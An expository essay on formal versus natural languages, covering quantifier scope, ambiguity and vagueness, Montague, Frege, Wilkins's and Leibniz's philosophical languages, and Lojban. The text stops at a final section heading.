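# Formalization and Communication: Would a Perfect Formal Language Express Meaning Better?

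## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A formal language has explicit rules that determine which expressions are well formed and what each one denotes. Predicate logic, the notation of arithmetic and programming languages are examples. A natural language, such as English or Mandarin, is one that people acquire and change through use. People have hoped that a formal language could express meaning better than natural languages at least since the seventeenth century, when Leibniz planned a notation in which reasoning would be calculation. Formalization means restating in a formal language something that a person first thought or said informally. The question is what people gain and lose by formalizing when they want to communicate a meaning to another person or a machine.

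The sentence "Every student read a book" shows why the idea attracts people. A logician can write it in two ways:

(1) ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

(2) ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

Here ∀x stands for "for every x", ∃y for "there is at least one y", → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and". Suppose there are three students, and Ann read *Emma*, Ben read *Dracula* and Carla read *Ulysses*. Formula (1) is true, since each student read some book. Formula (2) is false, since there is no one book that all three read. If all three had read *Emma*, both formulas would be true. Formula (2) entails formula (1), but not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the same pair of forms for "Every woman squeezed a man".

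English speakers rarely have trouble with such sentences. They generally prefer the reading that follows the order of the words, here (1), and process it faster, according to the experiments that Fang, Li and Cong (2025) review in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*. For Mandarin, the prevailing theory allows only that reading, although some experiments suggest that speakers accept the other one too. Even a careful prose paraphrase of the preferred reading can add a condition that the formula lacks. Fang and colleagues paraphrase "Every child climbed a tree" as each child climbing a different tree, but a formula on the pattern of (1) is also true if all the children climbed the same one.

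This kind of ambiguity need not cause misunderstanding. Grammatically, "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" can mean that the same person is in every accident, but nobody understands it that way. Hearers rule out that reading from context, which means everything besides the words that helps them find the meaning: the situation, earlier talk and shared knowledge.

### The two sets of rules

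The formation rules of predicate logic build formulas step by step. A predicate with the right number of variables, such as Read(x, y), is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so is (φ ∧ ψ), and if φ is a formula, so is ∃x φ. The rules for denotation start from an interpretation, which lays down what things there are to talk about and which of them each predicate is true of. After that there is one clause for each formation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) sets out two of them, using the notion of an assignment, a pairing of each variable with some thing:

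- φ ∧ ψ is true under an assignment g exactly when φ is true under g and ψ is true under g.
- ∃x φ is true under g exactly when φ is true under some assignment h that differs from g at most in what it pairs with x.

Evaluating formula (2) by such clauses means looking for a single book to pair with y and keeping it fixed while going through the students. For (1), the search for a book starts again with each student.

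A formula has only one reading because the rules can build it in only one way. Each step of the construction contributes to the meaning, so one construction yields one meaning. In *Universal grammar*, the logician Richard Montague (1970) made this unique construction a condition in his definition of a "disambiguated language". The condition, stated in algebraic terms, is that if two applications of the rules produce the same expression, they were applications of the same rule to the same parts.

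That guarantee holds only relative to an interpretation. The clauses for ∧ and ∃ don't settle whether an audiobook falls under Book or whether listening counts as Read. Whoever supplies the interpretation has to decide, so two people who agree on every rule of the logic can still misunderstand each other if they interpret Book or Read differently.

### Ambiguity and what people confuse with it

In everyday talk "ambiguous" covers almost any unclarity. A formal language does something different with each kind, so they need separate names.

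An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" and "Every student read a book" do. Formalization removes ambiguity by making the writer choose one meaning. This is a drawback when the writer had no view on which meaning to choose, or did not notice that there was a choice.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall" has only one meaning in "Ben is tall", but if Ben is of middling height, it is still unclear whether the word applies to him. The usual interpretation of a formal language pairs each predicate with a set, and every man is either in the set or outside it. Someone therefore has to choose a cutoff for Tall(x), say 185 centimetres, because the notation does not supply one. The predicate then expresses a somewhat different concept from the English word. Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication"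 for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one for a stated purpose.

Underspecification means leaving a detail unsaid because the hearer can infer it or because any choice will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ambiguity gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he is going to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has a perfectly clear meaning but leaves open which sister he will visit. Predicate logic leaves the same detail open with ∃y (Sister(y) ∧ Visit(y)), and would be a poorer language if it could not. A more troublesome example from the same entry is "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves open whether the meat comes cooked or raw. That hardly matters at a butcher's, but in a restaurant it would be a mistake to serve the filet raw.

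An implicature is something that a speaker conveys without saying it, and that the hearer infers from the choice of words and the situation. A teacher who reports that some of the students passed usually conveys that some did not. The obvious formula, ∃x (Student(x) ∧ Passed(x)), is true even if everyone passed, so the suggestion disappears in translation unless the writer adds it as a further conjunct. (How hearers arrive at such inferences is a subject of its own.)

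Words such as "I" and "here" each have a single meaning but refer to different things in different contexts. "I", for example, refers to a different person with each speaker. Montague handled this by evaluating a sentence relative to both a possible world and a context of use. In his example, "I am hungry", said by Jones to Smith, entails "thou art hungry", said on the same occasion by Smith to Jones. So formal methods can handle dependence on context, provided that someone lists in advance which features of the context matter.

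### Perfect in what respect, and better for what

Frege, who invented the first notation for quantifiers such as ∀ and ∃, tolerated some variation of sense in ordinary speech but wanted it kept out of the sciences of proof and a "perfect language". Besides freedom from double meanings, people have wanted such a language to express everything that needs saying, to let them reason by calculation, and to be one they can learn, write and read.

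A language can meet some of these demands and fail others. In propositional logic, letters stand for whole sentences and a few symbols join them. It has no ambiguity, and a truth table can test any inference in it. But it represents "Every student read a book" as a single letter, p, so it cannot express the difference between formulas (1) and (2). Predicate logic can express that difference and is just as unambiguous, but it falls short on calculation, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it is a logical truth.

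Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, describes 100 languages between the two extremes, each a constructed version of English with restricted vocabulary, grammar or meaning. He grades languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. English gets the lowest grade for precision and simplicity and the highest for the other two, while propositional logic gets the reverse. Kuhn finds no strong dependency between any two of the scales, because one can easily imagine languages at every combination of extremes. But such languages may be harder to build than to imagine, and English and propositional logic each give up two of these qualities to get the other two. The scheme has no separate scale for calculation.

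A recent example is CNL-P, a controlled language for writing instructions to AI models. Its designers' own paper, *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025), grades it 5 for expressiveness, 4 for naturalness and simplicity, and 3 for precision. CNL-P can express what English can because its users still write mostly in English, which is probably also why its precision is only in the middle of the scale.

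"Better" depends on the purpose. Kuhn classifies languages by whether they serve comprehension between people, translation, or formal representation, but notes that these labels describe problems rather than languages. The same language can change type when someone uses it for a new purpose. Four purposes matter most for the transfer of meaning.

Someone who stores information wants a later reader to recover it without having been there. An explicit formula helps, as long as the definitions of its predicates also survive. Formal languages have the clearest advantage in checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A person or a machine must first translate the informal claim into that language, and the proof assistant does not check the translation. When a machine translates the claim, the process is called autoformalization.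 The advantage does not carry over to persuasion, because a jury would not follow a closing speech in predicate logic, however valid the argument.

Instructing is the hardest to place. Here the intended meaning matters, which is what the speaker wants the hearer to understand or do, whether or not the words express it. A specification states what a program or system should do, in words or in a formal language. It is too permissive if it allows behaviour that nobody intended, and too restrictive if it rules out behaviour that somebody did intend. The restaurant order for filet mignon, taken as a complete specification, is too permissive because a raw filet satisfies it. Rewriting the order as a formula would not add the missing condition that the filet be cooked.

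### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

Montague came to reject the contrast drawn so far between natural and formal languages, after accepting it for most of his career. *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (2026) traces the change. In a 1964 textbook, he and Donald Kalish wrote that a systematic logic of ordinary English would be "either extremely laborious or impossible". In August 1967, after teaching a seminar in Amsterdam on Quine and Chomsky, he told a symposium that parts of English could be treated as precisely as predicate logic. His *Universal grammar* opens with the claim that there is "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians.

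Montague argued that one mathematical theory can cover the syntax and semantics of both natural and formal languages. Its central principle, compositionality, is that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of the way they combine. For example, if "walk" denotes the set of walkers and "sing" the set of singers, the syntactic rule that forms "walk and sing" is paired with a semantic rule that takes the intersection of the two sets. "John walks and sings" therefore entails "John walks", because anyone in the intersection is in both sets.

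Montague gives a sentence with two readings two derivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Montague explains his treatment of "Every man loves a woman". One derivation joins "every man" to "loves a woman". The other starts from "Every man loves him₁", where "him₁" is a placeholder, and replaces "him₁" with "a woman", which gives the reading that every man loves the same woman. Both derivations end in the same string of English words.

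This detail limits how far Montague's thesis can support the hope of a perfect language. In *Universal grammar* he obtains English expressions from fully bracketed ones by deleting the brackets and variables, and he notes that the resulting fragment of English is "syntactically ambiguous", while his logical language is not. Each derivation has a definite meaning, but people utter only the resulting strings, so the hearer has to work out which derivation was intended. English can therefore have an exact semantics and still leave a hearer unsure which of two exact meanings the speaker meant.

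McGinn's *Formal Languages and Natural Languages* argues that formal notations are part of natural language. A backwards E is a sign for "there exists", a phrase English already had, and any formula can be read out as a stilted English sentence. On this view, logic cannot improve on natural language, because it is natural language written in unfamiliar symbols. McGinn allows in a footnote that a formal language with no translation into English is possible in theory, but denies that logic textbooks contain one.

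He is right that speakers who want to be exact can often manage without symbols. "There is one book that every student read" is ordinary English and has only the reading in (2). His argument is weaker on what notation contributes. Without its brackets, a formula can be ambiguous in the same way as "He got drunk and fired or divorced". English can repair this example with "either", but such repairs get harder to follow as the nesting deepens. Frege reported that the more complex the relations became, the less he could reach the precision he needed in words. A formal language also excludes any formula that breaks its rules, while English allows careless sentences as well as careful ones.

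The philosopher Martin Stokhof doubts that natural languages are formal systems, though he doesn't deny that formal methods have taught linguists a great deal. In *Can Natural Language Be Captured in a Formal System?* (2018), he observes that Montague's thesis was a starting point for research, not a result of it. The better evidence for the thesis came later, from applications. For instance, a few formal properties distinguish the restricted set of quantifiers that natural languages actually have from the others that are logically possible.

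Stokhof stops short of a plain yes for two reasons. First, semanticists have used dozens of formal systems, some of them logically incompatible, which suggests that these systems are tools for describing English rather than models of what English is. Second, the systems have succeeded mainly with structural words such as "every", "and" and the tenses. Most nouns, verbs and adjectives are harder to formalize, because their meanings shift with the occasion and are hard to separate from general knowledge of the world. Radical contextualists conclude that no word has a meaning apart from its use in particular circumstances, and they point out that even "red" can apply to things in very different ways. Stokhof finds their examples suggestive but doesn't think they prove that nothing about meaning stays constant.

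Stokhof's own answer is "It depends", because he thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether meaning is formal in nature, only more and less useful ways of representing parts of it. *Hand or Hammer?* (Stokhof 2005), the slides for an earlier talk, compares natural language to a hand, which people use without reflection, and formal language to a hammer, which they pick up on purpose. The comparison fits the view that the two kinds of language serve different purposes better than it fits Montague's thesis or McGinn's, since a hammer is not meant to be an improved hand.

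However, the image leaves out that people understand a formal theory of meaning through the language whose meaning it describes. The clause for ∧ given earlier, for example, explains the symbol with the English word "and". For Stokhof, this sets the formal study of meaning apart from mathematical models of other things, though he grants that a successful formal theory lets people see and do things that would be harder in the words they began with.

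## Words built from basic concepts: Wilkins and Leibniz

In the seventeenth century several scholars planned languages in which each word would spell out a definition of the thing it named. The letters of the word for "flame" would show that a flame is a kind of fire, which the letters of the English word do not. John Wilkins (1668), an English clergyman and Fellow of the Royal Society, worked out the most elaborate of these languages in *An Essay Towards a Real Character, and a Philosophical Language*. He used "real character" to mean a written sign that stands directly for a thing or notion, such as the numeral 5, which readers all over Europe understand but pronounce differently.

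Wilkins begins with the faults of existing languages, such as words with several meanings, multiple synonyms and uncertain idioms. He concludes that the designer of a better language must first list every thing and notion that needs a name. He hopes that people who learn the names of things will be "instructed likewise in their Natures".

### One word, letter by letter

Wilkins sorted everything he thought worth naming into forty genera. They include elements, stones, metals, fish and beasts, but also naval and ecclesiastical relations. He divided most genera into six "differences" and most differences into about nine "species", which came to roughly 250 differences and 2,000 species. In the spoken form of the language, each genus has a syllable, each difference adds a consonant and each species adds a vowel. The consonant b marks the first difference, d the second and p the fourth. The vowel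 α marks the first species, a the second, e the third and i the fourth. The word for flame therefore takes three steps:

- De is the genus of elements.
- Deb is the first difference of that genus, fire.
- Debα is the first species of fire, flame.

Jorge Luis Borges made this series famous in his essay *John Wilkins's Analytical Language* (1942). The essayist Gwern quotes it at length in *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, using an English translation that spells the last word "deba". But α and a are different vowels in Wilkins's language, and Umberto Eco (1995) points out in *The Search for the Perfect Language* that Deba means comet. This matches the dictionary at the back of Wilkins's *Essay*, which lists flame as the first species of fire and comet as the second.

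The last letter of each word stands for a number. "Zibi", the word for elephant, means the fourth species of the first difference of beasts. That difference is "whole-footed", and it also contains the horse, the ass and the camel. A reader who knows the system can tell from "zibi" that an elephant is a whole-footed beast, but not what distinguishes it from a horse. Wilkins regarded this numbering as a defect. He also wrote that it would be desirable for names to resemble what they name, but he did not see how to do it, so he accepted that his character "must be by institution" (by convention).

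### Leibniz's arithmetic of concepts

Leibniz studied the *Essay* closely, but thought Wilkins had cared too much about international communication and too little about the logical relations between concepts. His own plan, the universal characteristic, was to assign signs to the simplest concepts, which he called the alphabet of human thought, and to combine these signs to represent all other concepts. People could then find out what follows from a statement by calculating with its signs.

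In one version, Leibniz matched each basic idea with a prime number and used multiplication and division to work out conceptual problems, according to The Awl's *The Realest Language*. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, traditionally defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, and "Every animal is a man" is false because 2 is not divisible by 6. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so anyone can recover the definition of man by factoring 6.

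The same method works for inferences. If every Greek is a man, the number for Greek is a multiple of 6 and therefore of 2, so every Greek is an animal.

The scheme breaks down with "No man is a stone" and "Some man is wise". Let lifeless be 5, hard 7 and wise 11, and define a stone, crudely, as something lifeless and hard, 35. The number for man, 6, is not divisible by 35, but this does not prove that no man is a stone, because 6 is not divisible by 11 either and some men are wise. Indivisibility shows only that one concept does not include another, not that the two exclude each other. Testing "Some man is wise" by looking for a number divisible by both 6 and 11, such as 66 for a wise man, also fails, because any two numbers have a common multiple. No two concepts can conflict as long as numbers record only what a concept includes, so "Some man is a stone" would pass the same test with 210.

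In papers of 1679 Leibniz therefore gave each term two numbers with no common factor, a positive one for what the concept includes and a negative one for what it excludes. With 13 for foolish, the example becomes:

| Term | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | +2 | −5 |
| Man | +6 | −5 |
| Stone | +35 | −2 |
| Wise | +11 | −13 |

"Every S is P" is now true if each of S's numbers is divisible by the corresponding number of P. "No S is P" is true if the positive number of one term shares a factor with the negative number of the other. "Some S is P" is true if there is no such shared factor, and "Some S is not P" is true if "Every S is P" is false. For example, no man is a stone, because man's negative number and stone's positive number share the factor 5. Some man is wise, because man's positive number, 6, shares no factor with wise's negative number, 13, and wise's positive number,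 11, shares none with man's negative number, 5. The rules also give the right result for a syllogism: if every man is an animal and no animal is a stone, then no man is a stone. Man's numbers are multiples of animal's, so they contain any factor that prevents an animal from being a stone.

This repair is ingenious, but it makes "Some man is wise" true whenever the two concepts are compatible, even if no wise man has ever lived. Leibniz did not expect calculation to settle such questions of fact. In 1714 he wrote that in his language all errors except errors of fact would be mistakes in calculation.

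Multiplication also ignores order, since 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2. Order doesn't matter when a concept is a list of features, but the product of the numbers for "king", "murder" and "brother" is the same whether a king murders his brother or his brother murders him. Predicate logic avoids this problem by giving each participant a separate place, as in Read(x, y). Leibniz wanted reasoning that others could check by calculation, and formal proof eventually made this possible without his prime numbers.

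### Where the basic concepts would come from

Calculation cannot show which concepts are basic and should be given primes. If a philosopher analyses "animal" as a living thing that can feel, "animal" is no longer basic, and its number has to change, along with the number of every concept that contains it. Leibniz once estimated that a few chosen men could finish the project in five years. By 1706 he doubted that he would be in a position to carry it out, and he never produced the list of basic concepts.

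Wilkins could not get even a fellow designer to agree with him. He recalls in his preface that he first drew up his tables of natural things to help someone else who was planning a language. This was George Dalgarno, who published his own scheme in 1661. Dalgarno rejected the tables because he thought a much shorter list would provide all the chief basic words. He wanted to name each species by joining a few general words, but Wilkins thought people could not define species accurately. Wilkins believed that people do not know the inner form that makes a thing what it is, and should be content to describe its properties and circumstances.

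Eco argues that Wilkins's basic concepts are not basic. The word for dog, Zitα, gives the animal's place among the beasts, and the word for wolf, Zitαs, marks the wolf as the dog's opposite. To learn how they differ, a reader has to turn to the tables, where Wilkins explains in English that the dog is noted for tameness and the wolf for "wildness and enmity to sheep". Eco compares Zitα to a pointer, which gives a computer the address of information stored elsewhere. Speakers would have to memorize that information, just as English speakers have to learn what a dog is.

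Simpler concepts can also be broken down further. Eco cites the French philosopher Degérando, who objected around 1800 that walking presupposes movement, place, a body with limbs, and a surface to walk on, and that each of these needs its own analysis.

The objection defeats the hope that names would teach people the natures of things. It does less damage to the more modest aim of giving each notion one unambiguous name, because a name can identify a notion without describing it, as a library shelf mark identifies a book. But readers would then have to learn what each name means from its definition, and Wilkins wrote his definitions in English.

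### Old knowledge and wrong letters

Each word in Wilkins's language records a classification, so it also records any mistake in that classification. His word for comet, *deba*, classifies comets as a kind of fire, although astronomers now know that they are bodies of ice and dust. Borges noticed that Wilkins classified the whale as a viviparous, oblong fish. English speakers could go on saying "whale" after zoologists decided that whales were mammals, but users of Wilkins's language would have had to change their word. Readers of older books would then have needed the old classification tables.

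Wilkins expected revisions. He asked the Royal Society to appoint people to amend his tables, and called the task the work of "a College and an Age". He thought newly discovered plants could probably join existing families by analogy. But each new word would need a place in the tables, and Eco observes that this presupposes some authority to assign it. Users also could not find new things by looking for unused words. Denα, for example, would name the first species of a ninth difference of elements, but the tables have no ninth difference. Wilkins's tables lack the quantitative order that let chemists work out roughly what would fill a gap in the periodic table.

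Some of Wilkins's divisions did not reflect even the science of 1668. He chose six differences per genus for convenience, and he split herbs into three genera because there were too many kinds for his system of letters. The botanist John Ray, who helped with the plants, complained that he had to keep the tables regular instead of following nature. Borges compared the tables to a Chinese encyclopedia, probably invented, in which the classes of animals include stray dogs and those that belong to the emperor. He concluded that there is "no classification of the universe that is not arbitrary and speculative". That is too sweeping, since chemists used the periodic table, which is also a classification, to predict elements that they later found. Wilkins's arrangement did prove useful within ordinary English, as one inspiration for Roget's *Thesaurus*, according to Salmon's *John Wilkins' Essay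 (1668)*.

Because the words for related things share most of their letters, a small slip usually produces another valid word. Eco found such a slip in the *Essay* itself. On page 415, Wilkins gives the word for tulip as Gαde, which means barley, instead of Gαpe. His tables support the correction. They list tulip as the third species of the fourth difference of herbs classed by their leaves, which gives p and e, and barley as the third species of the second difference, which gives d and e.

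English also has words that differ by one letter, such as "pear" and "bear". But pears and bears seldom appear in the same sort of sentence, so a reader who sees "ate a ripe bear" will spot the mistake and correct it. If someone writes in Wilkins's language that a farmer sowed Gαpe in spring, the reader has less reason to suspect that the writer meant barley, because the words that are easiest to confuse in that language often fit the same contexts.

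### Why numerals succeeded

Arabic numerals have the same weakness, since changing one digit always yields another number. People use them anyway, and protect important ones, such as bank account numbers, with check digits. So the risk of slips is not enough reason to reject a notation that is useful in other ways.

Numerals are also the best evidence for the hope behind both projects. To multiply 23 by 14, a schoolchild writes 230 for ten times 23 and 92 for four times 23, and adds them to get 322. The position of each digit shows whether it counts units, tens or hundreds, so multiplying by ten only requires adding a zero. Roman numerals such as XXIII and XIV have no comparable shortcut. Gwern quotes the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who credited good notation with "relieving the brain of all unnecessary work" and so increasing people's mental power. Leibniz had first-hand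 experience of this, having devised a notation for calculus that is still in use.

Gwern asks why nobody has achieved the same for thinking in general. He answers that a good notation contains knowledge about its subject and makes the operations that specialists need most often short and easy. The knowledge usually comes first. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism first appeared as twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others later reduced to the familiar four. The formula H₂O shows what water is made of, much as Wilkins wanted his words to show the natures of things, but chemists could write it only after they had discovered the elements. A single notation for every subject would have to contain knowledge that is useful in all of them. Some knowledge is that general, such as the scientific method, but Gwern thinks that people learn it well enough without a special language.

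Part of his case is weaker. He argues that all general programming languages are about equally expressive, because an interpreter lets a program written in one run in another, adding a fixed amount to its length. He admits that the added length may be large, and it can matter a great deal to people. Roman numerals can name 322, for example, but they are much harder to multiply than Arabic numerals. He also reports no noticeable gain in rationality among people who took up constructed languages such as Lojban, whose grammar follows predicate logic. He cites no controlled comparison, so there could still be a benefit that isn't conspicuous.

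Still, his explanation accounts for why predicate logic succeeded where Wilkins failed. Its signs for "every" and "if … then" are useful in any subject, but they carry no information about tulips, comets or whales. Logicians made the notation general by letting its users supply the vocabulary.

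## Sentences with only one reading: Frege, Lojban and messages between programs

Frege introduced the first notation of this kind in *Begriffsschrift* (1879), a short book whose title means "concept writing". He wanted to find out how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone, and a proof could settle this only if it had no gaps for a reader to fill unknowingly from intuition. He therefore designed the notation for testing proofs and left out everything that doesn't affect what follows from a sentence.

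"The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" has the same consequences as its passive version, which puts the Persians first, so both get the same formula in Frege's notation. English speakers choose between the two sentences depending on which side they want the listener to focus on. Frege deliberately left this difference out. He wanted a formula to contain everything that a correct inference needs, so that "nothing is left to guesswork".

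### How a formula fixes scope

Frege divided sentences into function and argument, as mathematicians do, rather than into subject and predicate, as earlier logicians had. If you take the first "Cato" out of "Cato killed Cato", the function "… killed Cato" remains. If you take out the second, you get "Cato killed …", and if you take out both, you get "… killed himself". A quantifier turns such a function into a general claim, for instance that the function is true of everything.

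Frege drew his formulas as branching lines, with a dip in a line to mark each quantifier. Everything to the right of the dip belongs to the quantifier's scope, which is the part of the formula where its letter keeps a fixed meaning. Modern notation uses brackets instead. Scope matters in a sentence such as "All the students did not pass", which English speakers can understand in two ways (¬ stands for "not"):

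(3) ¬∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x))

(4) ∀x (Student(x) → ¬Passed(x))

If Ann passed and Ben failed, (3) is true and (4) is false. In (3) the "not" is outside the scope of "every", and in (4) it is inside. Frege distinguished them by putting a small negation stroke to the left of the dip for (3) and to the right for (4). He had no separate sign for "there is", so he expressed "There are houses" as "Not everything is not a house".

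In Frege's notation, the scope of one quantifier can lie inside the scope of another, and the two must use different letters. The notation can therefore give "Every student read a book" a separate formula for each reading. A logic textbook, the Open Logic Project's *Multiple generality*, credits this insight largely to Frege, but also to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce.

A formula with one reading may still differ in meaning from the English sentence it replaces. With Frege's sign for "if", a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So "If the sun is shining, then 3 × 7 = 21" is true simply because 3 × 7 is 21. Frege pointed out that his sign does not express the causal connection people usually understand by "if".

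### The eye and the microscope

Frege compared ordinary language to the eye and his notation to a microscope. The eye has far more uses and adapts far better to different circumstances. A microscope is better when a scientist needs fine detail, but the design that makes it good at this makes it useless for everything else. Frege asked readers not to condemn his notation for being unsuited to other purposes.

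Frege thought the symbols of arithmetic, geometry and chemistry had each carried out Leibniz's plan in one field, and he hoped his notation could connect these fields and later take in mechanics and physics. He thought it might also help philosophers notice misconceptions that come from the wording of ordinary language. He admitted that it would distort thoughts too, since any physical means of expression probably does, but it would distort them differently and so still offer some protection against ordinary language's distortions. This is a better reason to state an important claim in both languages and compare them than to replace one language with the other.

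A notation can guarantee that each formula has one reading and still be hard to read. Few of Frege's contemporaries adopted his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, the *Begriffsschrift* was neither widely understood nor well received, and some scholars partly blame its two-dimensional notation. Later logicians kept his quantifiers but wrote them in a line.

### Seeing what follows from a formula

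Frege also had a more ambitious idea of perfection, writing in 1915 that if people had a logically perfect language, they might not need logic, because they could read it off the language. *Logic and the Myth of the Perfect Language* (Carapezza and D'Agostino, 2010) examines whether such a language is possible.

Ludwig Wittgenstein seemed to have found one for propositional logic. He proposed using a sentence's truth table as the sentence itself. "If p then q" becomes (TTFT)(p, q), where the four letters give its truth value when both p and q are true, when only q is, when only p is and when neither is. Its negation is (FFTF)(p, q), and the conflict between the two is easy to see. A tautology, a sentence that is true in every case, has a T in every position.

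The trouble with truth tables is their size. Carapezza and D'Agostino take an example from the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, in which a hotelkeeper counts one traveller twice and so claims to have put seven travellers in six beds, one to a bed. To state in propositional logic that this is impossible, a logician needs a letter for each pairing of a traveller with a bed, which makes 42 letters. The formula has 979 symbols in ordinary logical notation. Its truth table has a row for each combination of true and false letters, which makes 2⁴², or 4,398,046,511,104, rows.

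Another notation might be more compact, so Carapezza and D'Agostino set two minimum conditions for a logically perfect one. A program must be able to recognize its tautologies in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, such as its cube. Translating ordinary formulas into the notation must also be feasible. If a notation met both conditions, a program could quickly test whether any ordinary formula is a tautology by translating it and inspecting the result. But a theorem that Stephen Cook proved in 1971 implies that such a test would also give quick solutions to hundreds of other problems, including sudoku puzzles of any size. Most researchers believe that no such solutions exist, though nobody has proved it. A logically perfect language is therefore very probably impossible, even without quantifiers.

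Cook's theorem is about the hardest cases, and programs can test many large formulas that engineers care about. Carapezza and D'Agostino themselves mention systems that easily handle the seven travellers. They recommend a growing collection of logical languages, each good for part of the subject.

They also conclude that people cannot fully understand what a complicated formula says if they cannot tell whether it is a tautology. This seems too strong. Mathematicians understood Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. A language can make clear what a sentence means without making clear what follows from it, and a single reading requires only the first.

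### A spoken language with one parse per sentence

In the 1950s the American sociologist James Cooke Brown began work on Loglan, a language based on predicate logic that, unlike Frege's notation, was meant to be spoken. He wanted to test whether the language people speak affects how they think. A copyright dispute with Brown led the Logical Language Group to start a successor, Lojban, in 1987, according to FrathWiki's *Lojban*. The group designed Lojban so that a computer can parse every grammatical sentence in exactly one way.

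The Logical Language Group's reference grammar gives this example: *ro da poi prenu cu se batci de poi gerku*.

| Lojban | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ro da | for every x |
| poi prenu | that is a person |
| cu | (the main predicate comes next) |
| se batci | is bitten by |
| de | some y |
| poi gerku | that is a dog |

The sentence means that everyone is bitten by some dog. Since *ro da* comes before *de*, "every" has the wider scope, and different people can be bitten by different dogs. To say that one dog bites everyone, a speaker starts with the dog: *de poi gerku cu batci ro da poi prenu*. The order of the variables fixes their scope, so a Lojban speaker cannot freely switch between "bites" and "is bitten by" the way Frege could with the Greeks and the Persians.

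In predicate logic the first sentence would be ∀x (Person(x) → ∃y (Dog(y) ∧ Bites(y, x))). This formula is also true if there are no people, but the Lojban sentence is not, because in Lojban "every person" implies that there is at least one. So "every" can have exactly one meaning in each of two languages without having the same meaning in both.

Lojban also has rules for grouping words. "Little girls' school" can mean a school for little girls or a little school for girls. The Logical Language Group's *Pretty Little Girls' School* explains that in *cmalu nixli ckule* (small girl school) the first two words always go together, so the girls are small. To say that the school is small, the speaker has to insert *bo*, as in *cmalu nixli bo ckule*. Adding "pretty" makes five groupings possible, and Lojban can express each one.

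The guarantee depends on speakers knowing the rules. A learner who forgets *bo* still produces a grammatical sentence, but it has the other meaning, and nothing in the grammar alerts the listener to the mistake. The English phrase "little girls' school" is ambiguous, so a listener has a reason to ask what the speaker meant.

### What Lojban's grammar leaves open

Lojban speakers can combine two words into a compound called a *tanru*, such as *gerku zdani*, "dog house". The grammar determines that this is a kind of house and that it is related to a dog in some way, but not how. The house could be one that a dog lives in, one named after a dog, or even a dog that is a house for fleas.

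The Logical Language Group illustrates this with an example from Bill Clinton's presidency. Suppose a dog called Spot once chased Socks, the cat of Clinton's daughter. Spot is then connected to the White House, because Spot chased a cat whose owner's father lived there. On the loosest interpretation, that connection is enough to make the White House a *gerku zdani*.

The Logical Language Group calls these compounds ambiguous. In the terms used here, a compound that means "house with some relation to a dog" is underspecified, since it has one very general meaning. That meaning is true of nearly every house, so it tells a listener almost nothing. Speakers usually have one relation in mind, and the listener has to guess which. Lojban can avoid the guessing with a single word, *gerzda*. The group's *The meaning of lujvo* explains that the word's inventor defined it by choosing one useful relation,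 that a dog lives in the house. Someone has to make and teach such a choice for each new word. Speakers can also spell out the relation in a longer phrase, but the group accepts that this can take too much effort and that all speakers will use the loose compounds in practice.

Listeners also have to supply arguments that the speaker leaves out. Lojban's word for "good", *xamgu*, has places for the good thing, the person it is good for and the standard of goodness. *Ti xamgu zdani*, "This is a good house", fills only the first of these. A speaker can fill the other two to say that the house is good for you by my standard. *Viska mi* means that something sees me, and the listener has to work out from context what it is. To claim only that something or other sees me, a speaker says *da viska mi*. The Logical Language Group also points out that *le nanmu*, "the man", refers to something the speaker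 chooses to call a man. It may not be a man, and a listener who doesn't know which one the speaker means has to ask.

Spelling out the arguments does not make the predicates precise. *Barda nanla* means a boy who is big in the way that boys are big, but the grammar sets no height at which a boy becomes big. Similarly, a sentence can name the person whose standard of goodness applies without specifying how good something must be to meet that standard.

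Lojban makes explicit some things that English speakers often leave to inference. "Two things see me" can mean at least two or exactly two, but *re da viska mi* always means exactly two, and Lojban has another expression for "at least two". A teacher who chose the Lojban for "at least one student passed" when "every student passed" was available would probably still suggest that some failed, because listeners can wonder why a speaker chose one sentence over another, whatever the grammar. The Logical Language Group says on its website that ambiguity of meaning cannot be eliminated completely, because people attach different meanings to words based on their own experience. The group aims to reduce it, mostly by removing other kinds of ambiguity.

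### Speakers and tests

Lojban has very few speakers, though nobody knows exactly how many. The *List of conlangs by number of speakers* reports finding no reliable source for a figure. FrathWiki, a wiki for people who make languages as a hobby, gives a "very rough estimate" of about 20 speakers and 15 to 20 learners. The Logical Language Group's *Lojban around the world* reports about 500 subscribers to a mailing list, but people can subscribe without speaking the language.

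No good test of Lojban's benefits seems to exist. Brown's original question called for an experiment comparing people who learned Loglan with similar people who spent the same time learning something else, but nobody appears to have published one. Comparing today's Lojban speakers with everyone else would not show whether the language helps, because people who choose to learn a logical language were probably already interested in logic. A study would also need to measure whether listeners understood what speakers meant, not only whether learners reasoned better.

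### Messages defined by beliefs

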